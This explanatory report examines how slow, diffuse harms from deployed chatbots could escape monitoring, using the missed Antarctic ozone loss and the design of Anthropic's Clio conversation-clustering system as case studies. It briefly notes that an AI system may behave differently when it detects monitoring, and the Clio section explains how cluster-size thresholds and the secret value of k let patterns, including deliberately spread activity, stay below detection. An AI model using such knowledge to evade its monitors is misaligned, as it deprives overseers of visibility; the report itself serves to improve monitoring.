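# How slow, diffuse harms from deployed AI could escape monitoring, and what would catch them

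## What are slow, diffuse harms, and what does AI monitoring watch for now?

A slow, diffuse harm is damage that builds up over months or years and is spread so thinly across a population that no single case reveals it. Air pollution is the usual example. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) describes a chemical plant that vents waste into the air once a week. One release may matter very little. Many neighbours do not know they are breathing the waste, and a neighbour who develops asthma cannot tie the illness to the plant, because asthma has other environmental and genetic causes. The harm becomes visible only when somebody considers many releases and many patients together.

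Chatbots and other conversational AI systems now raise a similar worry. Over a billion people use them every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Companies and researchers already look for obviously dangerous answers, such as instructions for building a weapon. But a chatbot could give acceptable answers every time and still, over thousands of conversations, leave its users a little worse off. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply offers sympathy and a plausible interpretation of events, but over many sessions the replies may make any other interpretation harder to consider. They offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it happens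 in every system.

### Small, delayed, spread out

"Slow and diffuse" bundles together three properties that can occur separately.

A harm can be small for each person. A petrol pump that delivers half a per cent less fuel than it displays costs a driver perhaps thirty cents a visit. The loss is immediate, and an inspector with a measuring can would find it in minutes, but no driver will complain.

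The harm can be delayed. A teenager who plays loud music through headphones may lose a good deal of hearing and only notice at forty. By then the headphones are gone and nobody has a record of how loud the music was.

A harm can also affect many people at once. City lights hide the Milky Way from every resident, every night. Nobody has a neighbour with a better sky to compare with, and a child who grows up there does not know that anything is missing. Evenness matters as much as the number of people affected, because if the glare covered only one street, its residents would ask why.

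Someone looking for a harm with only one of these properties still has a way to detect it. When a harm has all three, its victims do not complain, cannot remember when it began, and have nobody unaffected to compare themselves with.

### From one user to a billion

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1% of adults get a first prescription for sleeping pills in any given year, and that using a chatbot raises the chance to 1.01%. For one user that is one extra chance in 10,000, too little to change anybody's habits. For a billion users:

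1,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100,000 extra prescriptions a year

These prescriptions are in addition to the 10 million that doctors would have written anyway. A doctor who used to write 100 a year now writes 101, and nothing distinguishes the extra patient from the others.

A small shift across a whole population can also cause a proportionally larger change at the edge of the distribution. Suppose scores on a skill follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and everyone loses three quarters of a point. No individual could feel the loss, but the share of people scoring below 70 would rise from 2.28% to 2.56%, which is 2.8 million more people in a population of a billion. If 70 is roughly the score below which people need help with everyday paperwork, the number who need help would grow by an eighth.

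Benefits multiply in the same way. Li and colleagues warn against assuming that repeated use does harm, since an assistant may make someone more confident or better at a difficult task, and studies of AI companions report short-term drops in loneliness. Multiplying an estimated rate by a billion also doesn't show that the estimate is right, and an effect of one in 10,000 is hard to measure. An average can hide one badly affected group, but a careless search through many subgroups will turn up patterns that are not real.

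### Which harms might look like this

Researchers have proposed several possible slow, diffuse harms. This report later discusses the evidence on each, along with the question of how to trace a change to AI.

- People who hand a task to AI may get worse at doing it alone, a loss that *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) discusses under the name of cognitive deskilling.
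- Some users may come to rely on a chatbot for comfort to the point of emotional dependence, one of the risks to personal autonomy in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).
- If hundreds of millions of people consult a few chatbots that all talk in much the same way, their ideas and their writing may converge; *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) includes "ideological flattening" in its chain of possible harms.
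- AI-made text and AI-mediated news may weaken journalism and the public's ability to tell true from false, a concern of the United Nations panel.
- Employers may give AI the simple tasks on which beginners used to learn, leaving fewer first jobs.

It is hard to know how seriously to take the list because there is little evidence about how these effects accumulate. The United Nations panel writes that existing evidence on individual and collective effects provides snapshots, "but not the cumulative trajectory". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the idea that small losses of autonomy could add up to damage across society as highly speculative, but also notes that methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects are lacking. Sceptics can fairly cite the first point, but a lack of findings is weak evidence against these harms when nobody has the methods to detect them.

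### Terms for reading a monitor

The sleeping-pill example will do for the basic vocabulary as well.

The *baseline* is the level and normal variation of a quantity before the suspected cause was present. If the prescription rate varied between 0.97% and 1.03% in the ten years before chatbots, that range is the baseline; one year's figure would not be enough. Somebody has to collect this data beforehand, and AI spread so fast that there was little time to do it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, as the United Nations panel notes, so a quantity that nobody was measuring before its launch in 2022 has no clean baseline.

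The *background rate* is how often an outcome occurs for reasons unrelated to the suspected cause, here 1% a year. A high background rate makes extra cases hard to notice. If the same 100,000 people had developed an almost unheard-of disease instead, doctors would have noticed quickly.

*Exposure* means how many people use or are affected by a system, and how heavily. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define it as "the opportunity for harm to occur" and distinguish it from harm per unit of exposure. For example, if chatbot conversations double in a year while harms rise by half, harm per conversation falls by a quarter. Raw counts of reported incidents don't account for exposure, and they also rise when people become more willing to report.

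A *false alarm* is a warning caused by chance alone. Suppose an analyst raises an alarm whenever a figure falls outside the range that holds 95% of ordinary years. If she watches 200 figures, she will get about ten alarms a year even when nothing is wrong. She can widen the range to reduce false alarms, but then she will miss more small, real changes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes this tension between sensitivity and the burden of frequent alerts, and suggests that it may get worse as AI systems and their monitors grow.

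*Ground truth* is a trusted, separate measurement used to check an instrument or a monitor. For the prescription figures, it might be the pharmacies' own records. For software that guesses from a conversation whether the user is lonely, it might be an interview with that user.

Finally, *detection*, or showing that something has changed, is different from *attribution*, or showing what changed it. A prescription rate of 1.2% would be plainly outside the baseline, but a recession or a new pill in the same years could also explain it. Even when use and outcome are firmly linked, the outcome may have led to the use. As Li and colleagues point out, using a chatbot may make someone isolated, isolation may lead them to use a chatbot, or both. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that showing causes requires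 joining three kinds of information: where firms build AI models into products, how people use those products, and what impacts and incidents follow. Different parties tend to hold this information. For instance, an application's developer receives the usage data, while employment figures come from a statistics office.

### The six kinds of monitoring in NIST AI 800-4

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sets out six categories for what people measure on an AI system after its release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published this survey of the field in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

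| Category | Guiding question | A difficulty that practitioners or researchers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Performance can decline gradually, and trusted data to check it against are scarce |
| Operational | Does the service stay up and consistent? | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Research on how people and AI change each other is thin |
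| Security | Can the system withstand attack and misuse? | A system may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and directives? | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Measures of benefit to people are still undefined |

The authors drafted their categories from an initial 23 papers, with some help from three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside specialists and one with 157 people. (The document gives the total as over 250, but its counts add up to 216.) The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop quotations by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The document is therefore a good guide to what practitioners find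 difficult, but it cannot show how many companies carry out each kind of monitoring or how well they do it.

A slow, diffuse harm would belong mostly in the last row of the table, with some overlap into human factors. But even that row focuses on the AI system, since it covers "system properties that have wide downstream impacts". To keep the task manageable, Rao and colleagues limit the document to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out societal indicators and broader economic trends. That is reasonable for a document about monitoring systems, but it means a company could do everything in the table perfectly and never test whether its users still write as well without help, or count how many school-leavers found work.

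The gaps in monitoring large-scale impacts are basic. Workshop participants were still asking how to define impact. Rao and colleagues also discuss an earlier paper's question of whether incident reports can capture a harm "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level". *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives reason to doubt that they can, because harms that accumulate slowly rarely produce an event that anyone could report. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, there may also be no central company that sees how people use them.

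Rao and colleagues list long-term tracking under functionality, as an overhead. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and one said that some measurements need tracking over a long period. Rao and colleagues also cite research on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to that research, long-term tracking may be necessary to find "delayed and diffuse impacts". Their open questions include one participant's question about how to monitor with a long-term perspective instead of reacting to incidents. Other participants mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data happen to be available.

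Research has a similar focus. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences for keywords. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 dealt with AI safety, and 10 dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. The real total must be higher, because a keyword search misses papers that use other words and psychologists mostly publish elsewhere, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that such threats get less attention partly because they are less "tangible". A reviewer can point to an abusive sentence much more easily than to a fading skill.

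### Five places to lose a harm

Li and colleagues give three reasons why accumulating harms are hard to see: they lack a striking event, their causes are hard to separate, and they are awkward to measure. For someone designing a monitor, it is more useful to ask at which step a harm is missed. A real harm has to get through five steps before anyone acts on it, and failure at an early step makes success at the later ones impossible.

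1. Nobody measures the outcome. If no one tests unaided writing, a decline in unaided writing leaves no trace in any database, however good the company's own logs may be.
2. Somebody measures it, but software discards the reading. Data pipelines, the chains of programs that clean and sort measurements, often put a quality flag on values that look wrong, which usually removes them from the main analysis. Satellite readings of the ozone loss over Antarctica got such a flag.
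3. The reading survives, but noise hides the trend. A rise from 1.00% to 1.01% is invisible at first in a series that wanders between 0.97% and 1.03% by itself.
4. The trend is clear, but nobody can show the cause. When almost everyone uses AI, few unexposed people remain for comparison, and plenty of other things have changed in the same years.
5. The cause is reasonably clear, and still nobody acts. Companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source", in the words of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments have a different problem: if they wait for firm evidence, the United Nations panel cautions, it may arrive too late to be of use.

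## How was ozone loss over Antarctica missed, and what revealed it?

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it lies between about 10 and 35 kilometres above the ground, where it absorbs more than 90% of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the late 1970s the ozone over Antarctica began to thin every southern spring (September to November). By 1984 the spring layer over Halley, a British research station, was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, by UKRI, the British research funding agency. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole continent since 1978, and several countries measured it from the ground, but few people heard about the loss before May 1985.

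### What scientists expected

Scientists measure the ozone above a place in Dobson units (DU). If all of that ozone were brought down to sea level at 0 °C, it would form a layer about 3 millimetres thick in most places. Each hundredth of a millimetre is one Dobson unit, so a 3-millimetre layer is 300 DU.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how CFCs could destroy ozone. Stolarski's *History of the study of atmospheric ozone* explains their argument step by step. CFCs do not dissolve in rain and react with almost nothing, so they build up in the air and slowly drift upwards. High in the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom takes part in reactions that destroy ozone and comes out unchanged,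 so it can destroy more.

The theory put the damage about 40 kilometres up. There is little ozone at that height, so the total would hardly change. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, give the figure that scientists expected at the time as about 1% per decade, averaged over the globe. On a layer of 300 DU that is 3 DU in ten years. Ozone varies naturally by far more than that, and few instruments hold their calibration so well, so nobody expected to see the loss for a decade or longer. (Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters both worked on NASA's ozone satellites, and much of what follows depends on their account.)

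Another weakness of the forecast was that it came from models that treated the atmosphere as a single column of air at 30° north, roughly the latitude of Cairo. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) complained in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, the paper that made the loss famous, that results from such models were "often accepted by default as global estimates". At Halley, a third of the spring ozone disappeared in well under a decade. If the layer started at 300 DU, the loss was 100 DU, more than thirty times the predicted change, and it happened in a season and a region where hardly anyone was looking for it.

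### How the satellite software estimated ozone

Nimbus-7, which NASA launched in October 1978, carried two ultraviolet instruments. The Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) mapped total ozone around the world, and SBUV also estimated how much ozone lay at different heights. Both measured sunlight that the atmosphere and the ground reflected back to space. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so a dimmer signal generally means more ozone.

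Working backwards from light to ozone is harder than it sounds. Many different vertical arrangements of ozone could send back nearly the same light, and a small error in the light can produce an absurd answer. Bhartia and McPeters trace the remedy to a 1967 paper by J. V. Dave and Carleton Mateer, who gave the calculation a set of realistic arrangements to start from. In outline, the software of the early 1980s worked like this:

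1. Scientists drew up 21 standard profiles, each a table of how much ozone lies at each height. They used measurements from balloons, rockets, satellites and the ground. The totals ran from 200 to 650 DU.
2. For each profile they calculated how much light would return to the satellite.
3. The software compared the measured light with these calculated values and estimated a total from the profiles that came closest.
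4. It then checked the result against set limits. If the total was below 180 DU, the software added a quality flag.

At 225 DU the software could work between two standard profiles that scientists had built from real measurements, but at 150 DU it had no lower profile to use. Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?* (2017) explains that the method relies on the real atmosphere being close to one of the standard profiles, so that a small difference in light corresponds to a proportionate difference in ozone. Far from any profile, this relationship no longer holds, and a strange signal could have several causes.

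TOMS made about 50 million measurements a year, and a few were wrong because of encoding errors, bad transmission or noise when the Sun was low, so some flags were bound to be correct. Flagging values below 180 DU looked sensible because nobody had reliably reported total ozone that low anywhere before 1983.

To process the low readings, the NASA team later made new profiles by extrapolating linearly from the existing ones at 250 and 200 DU. To use invented figures, if a layer of air held 50 DU in the 250 DU profile and 40 DU in the 200 DU profile, it would get 30 DU in a 150 DU profile. Balloon measurements later showed that the real ozone was distributed differently in the lower stratosphere, but Bhartia and McPeters found that the errors in the resulting maps were not large.

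A limit of this kind can also miss a gradual decline, because it tests each reading by itself. Suppose the October low at one spot went from 290 DU to 265, 240, 210 and then 175 in successive years. The software would pass the first four readings, although more than a quarter of the ozone had gone by the fourth. October 1983 was the first month in which the actual values over Antarctica fell far enough to trigger the flags in large numbers.

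### Early signs, 1978 to 1983

Rejected data had shown an odd pattern years earlier. In the winter of 1978, Thomas Kleespies, a young programmer on NASA's ozone team, was helping to reprocess 1970 and 1971 readings from an older satellite, Nimbus-4. He mapped where the software had failed to produce a usable figure, and the failures were mostly over the Antarctic. One of about eight possible reasons for failure was an ozone total below a limit that he remembers as 200 DU. Kleespies (2015) recalls in *Discovering the ozone hole* that the senior scientists argued about the map for most of an hour and then moved on without an answer.

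Kleespies's claim that he discovered the ozone hole, or at least an early sign of it, is doubtful. The readings date from before the steady decline, and Bhartia and McPeters say only that the occasional low values from Nimbus-4 could have been measurement errors or something real. But because of these low values, people who worked with the satellites were used to seeing figures of about 200 DU over Antarctica by 1983, so another one would not have alarmed them.

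Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, measured ozone at Syowa station in Antarctica from February 1982 to January 1983 and found unusually low values in spring. He presented them at a conference in Greece in 1984. According to Martin Heimann, in a reader's comment under Schmidt's article, people there told Chubachi to check his calibration. The conference proceedings and a Japanese polar journal published the results, but few people noticed them. The suspicion was unfortunate but understandable, because Chubachi had only about one year of special observations and Syowa's longer record was patchy, so nobody could tell whether ozone was declining or had been low for just one year.

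The British Antarctic Survey, which runs Halley, was also getting low readings. On 10 October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, a physicist there, wrote to NASA's Wallops centre in Virginia. He reported values of around 200 DU, asked whether satellites could confirm them and wondered whether the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico might be responsible. Wallops was the wrong place to ask because it measured ozone from the ground and from balloons and rockets, while the satellite instruments belonged to the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland. An official at Wallops replied on 29 November that he had passed the letter to a colleague, Alfred Holland. Bhartia and McPeters found no record that Holland contacted anyone at Goddard.

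Shanklin also wrote to the Satellite Ozone Analysis Center, an American group, and nobody there replied. In a comment under Schmidt's article, he explained that the center told the British stations when satellites would pass overhead so that observers could take readings at the same moment. Cambridge received the readings by telex and forwarded them. The center was therefore already collecting British ground readings to check satellites, but Goddard's ozone team seems to have known nothing about them.

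Even a letter to the right people at NASA would not have got a quick answer. Contamination had damaged the optics of both Nimbus-7 instruments within a year of launch, and an international panel judged the instruments unfit to track the small changes that the models predicted. NASA did not find a way to correct the total-ozone record until about 1983. Processing also ran about nine months late because computers were slow and data did not travel over digital links, so NASA had no usable figures for October 1983 until the summer of 1984.

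### What NASA found in 1984

The software processed the October 1983 readings in mid-1984, and the number of low-ozone flags jumped. The Goddard team reasonably suspected the instrument, because the satellite was designed to last one year and was now in its sixth. But the readings from the rest of the world looked normal.

The team then looked for ground measurements to check the satellite data against. The world's ozone stations sent their figures to an archive in Canada, which published them in the Red Books. For October 1983, the team had figures from one Antarctic station, the American base at the South Pole, which had been a reliable check in the past. The station reported about 300 DU, while the satellite readings were below 180.

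The satellite was right. Observers at the South Pole had taken their readings on the wrong wavelengths, and the figures could not be corrected later. The station's scientists withdrew them in a paper in 1986. But in the summer of 1984, Goddard had strange values from an ageing satellite and ordinary values from a trusted station, and most scientists would have doubted the satellite.

In the Antarctic spring of October 1984, the South Pole station this time sent its figures directly to Goddard, and they agreed with the satellite data. In December the team submitted an abstract to a conference to be held in Prague in August 1985. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published in *Nature* in May, before the conference met. The Prague talk showed that the loss covered the whole continent, and on 7 November 1985 *The New York Times* printed one of the satellite images.

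In August 1986 Richard Stolarski and colleagues at NASA published the satellite record in *Nature*, using the extra low profiles. From 1979 to 1985 the lowest October average over Antarctica fell by 40%, and ozone in the ring of higher levels around the hole fell by 20%. The satellite values for October 1983 matched those from Halley.

Satellites had much better coverage than any ground station, and their images did a lot to help the public grasp the loss. But the Goddard team needed an accurate ground measurement before it trusted the satellite data, and the one it had was wrong.

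### Why Halley's record worked

Halley used a Dobson spectrophotometer, a type of instrument that the British physicist Gordon Dobson invented in the 1920s. It compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. The more ozone there is overhead, the weaker the first becomes relative to the second. Leaving out corrections for scattering by air and dust:

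ozone = (N − N₀) ÷ (a × m)

N is the logarithm of the ratio of weakly to strongly absorbed light at the ground, and N₀ is what N would be above the atmosphere. The term a is the difference in how strongly ozone absorbs the two wavelengths, and m is the length of the sunlight's path through the ozone relative to a vertical path. The South Pole figures could be wrong even if the instrument worked perfectly, because readings on other wavelengths do not match the value of a.

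If N₀ drifts over the years and nobody corrects it, ozone appears to rise or fall, so a slow fault could look like a slow loss. Farman (1977), in *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations*, found inconsistent values of N₀ among the instruments at Halley and a second British station, settled on better ones and recalculated the readings back to 1957. This gave the British a reliable baseline before the steep losses.

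By the early 1980s the British had several other reasons to believe their figures, which Shanklin described in the interview *Jon Shanklin* (Norton, 1999). On his first trip to Antarctica, in the summer of 1981 to 1982, he took a new Dobson instrument to Halley and ran it beside the old one for a fortnight. The two agreed once he replaced the maker's temperature correction, which was wrong in the cold. Observers changed every two years without any matching jump in the data, and regular tests with standard lamps showed no seasonal fault. It is also hard to think of an instrument fault or an observer's bad habit that would appear every October and disappear by March.

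Halley's location also helped, because the station is often well inside the region of low ozone and its values change little from one day to the next. At Faraday, another British station near the edge of that region, ozone could jump by half overnight, which made a trend much harder to see. At the South Pole, the Sun stays too low for measurements until most of the seasonal loss is over.

Observers had been sending home handwritten sheets, and about a decade's worth was still unprocessed in Cambridge when Shanklin joined in 1977. He had staff type them in and wrote programs to calculate the ozone totals. For a public open day, he compared the current year's figures with those from about a decade earlier, expecting to show that spray cans and the supersonic airliner Concorde had done no harm. But the current year's October values were lower. Shanklin later thought the backlog may have helped,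 because someone who processes each month's data as it arrives has less reason to look back ten years.

Goddard could not use any of this because the British did not send Halley's data to the Canadian archive. Neither Bhartia and McPeters nor Schmidt explains why, but Shanklin's interview suggests at least part of the answer. The British calibrated their instruments on the spot using a Langley plot. As the Sun sinks, m grows and N changes linearly with it, and extending that line back to m = 0 gives N₀. One day's result is rough, and Shanklin preferred to wait for several more years of data before settling the calibration. In 1999 he was still planning improvements before lodging the record with the world data centre. Full details also took more than a year to come back by ship. These are good reasons to delay a final version but weaker reasons to withhold a provisional one. Although the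 British did not share Halley's data, Shanklin could and did look up data from the other Antarctic stations in the Red Books.

### Why the British team waited

Shanklin told Norton that he began to notice low spring values in the late 1970s, though he was unsure of the dates and suspected that later events had affected his memory. Even if the signs were not persuasive until about 1982, the paper took another two or three years.

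Joseph Farman, who led the work, had what seemed a sound reason to discount the low October readings. Ozone over Antarctica rises when the stratosphere warms in spring, and the timing of that warming varies from year to year, so a low October could easily follow a high one. Earlier work on the British data had found that ozone varied least from day to day in the southern autumn, so February or March seemed the best time to look for a small loss caused by CFCs. The team looked then and found no clear change. The actual loss was large and occurred in spring, when ozone varied more.

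When the next October was low too, Farman still wasn't convinced. Shanklin worked through more of the Halley record and on 2 November 1984 wrote up the case that the decline was systematic, which persuaded both Farman and Brian Gardiner, the third member of the team. Farman then wanted to explain the decline, so he worked on the chemistry while Shanklin checked the data again and Gardiner urged him to publish. In Shanklin's view, Farman might have gone on checking indefinitely.

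The published explanation was that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine. This was partly right, but it left out crucial reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. In late 1985 scientists were also considering changes in air movement and the solar cycle as causes, and an aircraft campaign in 1987 established that chlorine was responsible. The evidence for the decline did not depend on any of these explanations. If Farman had published the graph in 1983 without a theory, NASA would have had a reason to question the South Pole figures, though he might have been largely ignored, as Chubachi was.

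### Did NASA's computer throw the data away?

In a popular version of the story, NASA would have found the hole first, but its computer discarded the low readings as errors, and nobody looked at them until the British paper came out. Statisticians came to use it as a warning about methods that ignore extreme values. In 1990 the German mathematician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to find out whether it was true. He traced a newspaper version to people who could not document it and eventually wrote to McPeters, whose reply appears in full in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990).

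McPeters called the story a myth and said it began when a colleague who was not directly involved in ozone processing at the time gave a wrong answer on the American television programme *NOVA*. The software was built so that "data are never just thrown out", and the team had been studying the flagged values since July 1984. NASA's accounts conflict, however, as NASA Earth Observatory's *Research Satellites for Atmospheric Sciences, 1978-Present* repeats the old version, in which the software set the readings aside and people "simply overlooked" them.

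Farman gave a different account in an oral history for the British Library, which another reader quotes under Schmidt's article. He said that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and that "no-one was actually told". He thought someone should have programmed the system to report how much data it disregarded each month. He was scathing about an agency that would spend millions of dollars on a satellite and not pay one person to look at the data. But he too said that NASA had kept the readings.

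The accounts differ on several details:

| Question | McPeters and Bhartia | Schmidt | Farman |
|---|---|---|---|
| What set off a flag? | Less than 180 DU (1990 letter); values far outside 200 to 650 DU (2018 paper) | Less than 180 DU | An upper and a lower limit, with no figures |
| When did NASA process October 1983? | July 1984 (letter); June 1984 (paper) | From August 1984 | No date |
| When did NASA know? | It found the problem within hours of processing and was confident by December 1984 | It was confident by December 1984 | Around January 1985 |
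| Who heard about the flags? | Data managers and the science team | The Goddard team | Nobody |

The conflicting figures for the threshold probably describe different things, with 200 DU being the lowest value in the standard profiles and 180 DU the limit in the code. If so, a reading of 190 DU could have passed without being flagged, even though it was lower than anything in the profiles.

The dates in mid-1984 are only weeks apart, and people recalled them years later. The difference between McPeters's letter and the paper he wrote with Bhartia 28 years afterwards is more interesting. According to the letter, the team decided to report the low values because careful checks had found nothing wrong with them. In the paper, McPeters and Bhartia wrote that the South Pole readings of October 1984 confirmed the values. Both accounts may be true, but the team sounds bolder in the letter.

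The best evidence against the popular story is the December 1984 abstract, because it does not depend on anybody's memory. Its title refers to "anomalously small ozone densities" in October 1983 and 1984, so NASA scientists had found the low values and believed them months before the British paper appeared. The January date Farman gave is only slightly later, and it isn't clear whether he meant that NASA knew about its own low values or about his. The abstract cannot confirm that the team spotted the flags within hours. Only people defending their own work have said so, and even if they are right, the speed is somewhat less impressive because data processing was running nine months behind the satellite.

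Farman's complaint that "nobody was told" is wrong about the Goddard team but largely right about everyone else. The team did not publish its monthly rejection rate, the share of readings that its software flagged. Bhartia and McPeters describe a "large rejection of data over Antarctica", so a published monthly figure for that region would have shown the jump in the summer of 1984. Someone in Cambridge could have matched it to the ozone record from Halley in an afternoon. None of the other accounts here supports Farman's figure of 70%, but his complaint would still hold if the true figure were half that.

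Bhartia, in an interview with Hansen (2012) in *Discovering the ozone hole*, said that there were hints of the ozone loss in 1981 but that it was clear only in about 1983. Norton asked Shanklin why nobody at NASA saw the decline before the summer of 1984 if it was already visible in the satellite data for earlier years. Shanklin answered that what people see depends on how they look at the data, and that the satellite teams were interested in current conditions. The flag also made the decline easier to miss, because few readings until October 1983 were low enough to set it off, and people relying on it would not have graphed the values that passed.

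Schmidt concludes that poor communication and separate groups of researchers slowed the discovery more than faith in algorithms did. That seems right for the last year and a half of the delay, but it leaves out the earlier years. By then the decline was already in the British paper records and much of it was on the satellite data tapes, but the people responsible for each had good reasons not to look at the October data.

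The effect of the delay is harder to estimate. UKRI cites a 2015 analysis in which the consultancy Deloitte estimated that, without the British discovery, the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting CFCs, would have come five to ten years later. Schmidt thinks NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would have reported the hole soon anyway. Schmidt has the better case, because NASA had already submitted its abstract for the Prague conference.

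### Where each failure belongs

The Antarctic loss ran into trouble at all five of the steps where a harm can get lost, although people were measuring ozone throughout.

| Step | What went wrong with Antarctic ozone | What got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody measures the outcome | Halley measured it, but its data were not in the archive, so Goddard had no such record to check | The British paper of May 1985 |
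| Software discards the reading | Flags took the lowest values out of the main analysis, and the faulty South Pole figures made the flags look correct | A jump in the number of flags, then good South Pole readings in October 1984 |
| Noise hides the trend | Spring values swung so much that the British looked in autumn, and the Nimbus-7 optics had deteriorated | A consistent record from one station over more than 25 years |
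| Nobody can show the cause | Farman held back the observations while he looked for an explanation | Publication with a partly correct theory, then fieldwork |
| Nobody acts | Shanklin's letter reached people who could not check the satellite and did not pass it to those who could | No one followed it up; both teams found the loss separately |

The last row fits least well, because Shanklin was asking a question and had no firm cause to report. His letter would also have been more useful in June 1984 than when it arrived. By that June, the Goddard team had readings from one ground station that contradicted its satellite, and Wallops had his letter about a second station whose readings agreed with the satellite.

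## How can a monitoring pipeline discard the signs of a new harm?

People who build a data pipeline have to guess what the data will contain, and they write their guesses into the software as a range of plausible values, a list of categories or a minimum group size. When a record doesn't fit, the software marks it as an error, leaves it out as noise or files it under "other". This is usually right, because most odd records are errors or noise. But records of a new harm can also look odd, as those of the ozone loss did, because nobody planned for it.

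Conversations are harder to screen than ozone readings. An ozone reading is a single number, so a scientist who distrusts the 180 DU limit can lower it and run the data again. Before anyone can apply a limit to a conversation, software must identify what the text is about, and that step can discard the important part.

### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, published most of its design, including the instructions that they gave to the models. The 2024 version works roughly like this:

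1. *Extraction.* Clio takes a random sample of conversations. For each one, a small Claude model answers a question such as what the user asked for. The answer is at most two sentences long and leaves out names.
2. *Clustering.* Another program turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the answers into *k* groups, or clusters. Analysts choose *k*, which can run to many thousands.
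3. *Size check.* Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. *Summary.* A larger Claude model reads 50 answers from a cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a short description. Claude also arranges the clusters under broader headings.
5. *Audit.* A model rates each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes any cluster whose description gives away private information.

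The size check protects people who could be identified from a description even if it doesn't name them. If three accounts formed a cluster about closing a family bakery in a mining town, the neighbours could guess who was asking. Clio needs a separate minimum number of accounts because one person can have hundreds of conversations about the same bakery. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

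The same check removes rare topics, habits of small communities and new behaviour that has not yet spread. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is poor at finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a pattern is absent. They also keep *k* secret, because people running many fake accounts could use it to calculate how much they could do without forming a cluster of their own. A harmful pattern can also stay below the limit without anyone trying to hide it.

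Clio's accuracy test gives little evidence of how well it handles small patterns. The team generated 19,476 artificial chats on 20 topics, and Clio put 94% of them under the right topic. But the topics averaged nearly 1,000 chats each, none was small, and the team had chosen them all beforehand.

The extraction step loses some information. When staff compared 200 conversations with their summaries, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations on several subjects. Someone might spend an hour on a spreadsheet and then ask whether she should stop speaking to her sister. If the summary mentions only the spreadsheet, the later steps can't recover the question about her sister.

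Anthropic switches off the size check and the audit for safety investigations, in which a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. A small cluster may therefore be missing from published research but visible inside the company. Outside researchers don't get this access. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran analyses for Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on about 250,000 conversations each. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that Anthropic suppressed results below its minimum numbers of conversations and users.

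### Sixty topics of 33

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a sample of a million conversations includes 1,980 in which someone has already made a decision, asks the assistant to approve it, gets approval and then asks again in different words. They are asking about paint colours, a cough, a message to a former boyfriend and so on, 60 topics in all, with 33 conversations on each. Clio groups conversations by what the user asked for, so suppose each topic forms its own cluster. If the minimum size is 50:

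60 clusters × 33 conversations = 1,980 conversations, all in clusters that are 17 short of the minimum

The software drops every sign of the pattern, so none appears in the published results, even though the pattern occurs in about one conversation in 500. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 198,000 a day.

Whether the pattern survives depends on settings unrelated to how harmful it is. If the sample were twice as large and *k* stayed the same, each cluster would hold 66 conversations, and all 60 clusters would pass. They would also pass if the minimum were 30. Even then, an analyst would have to notice what 60 titles about paint and coughs had in common.

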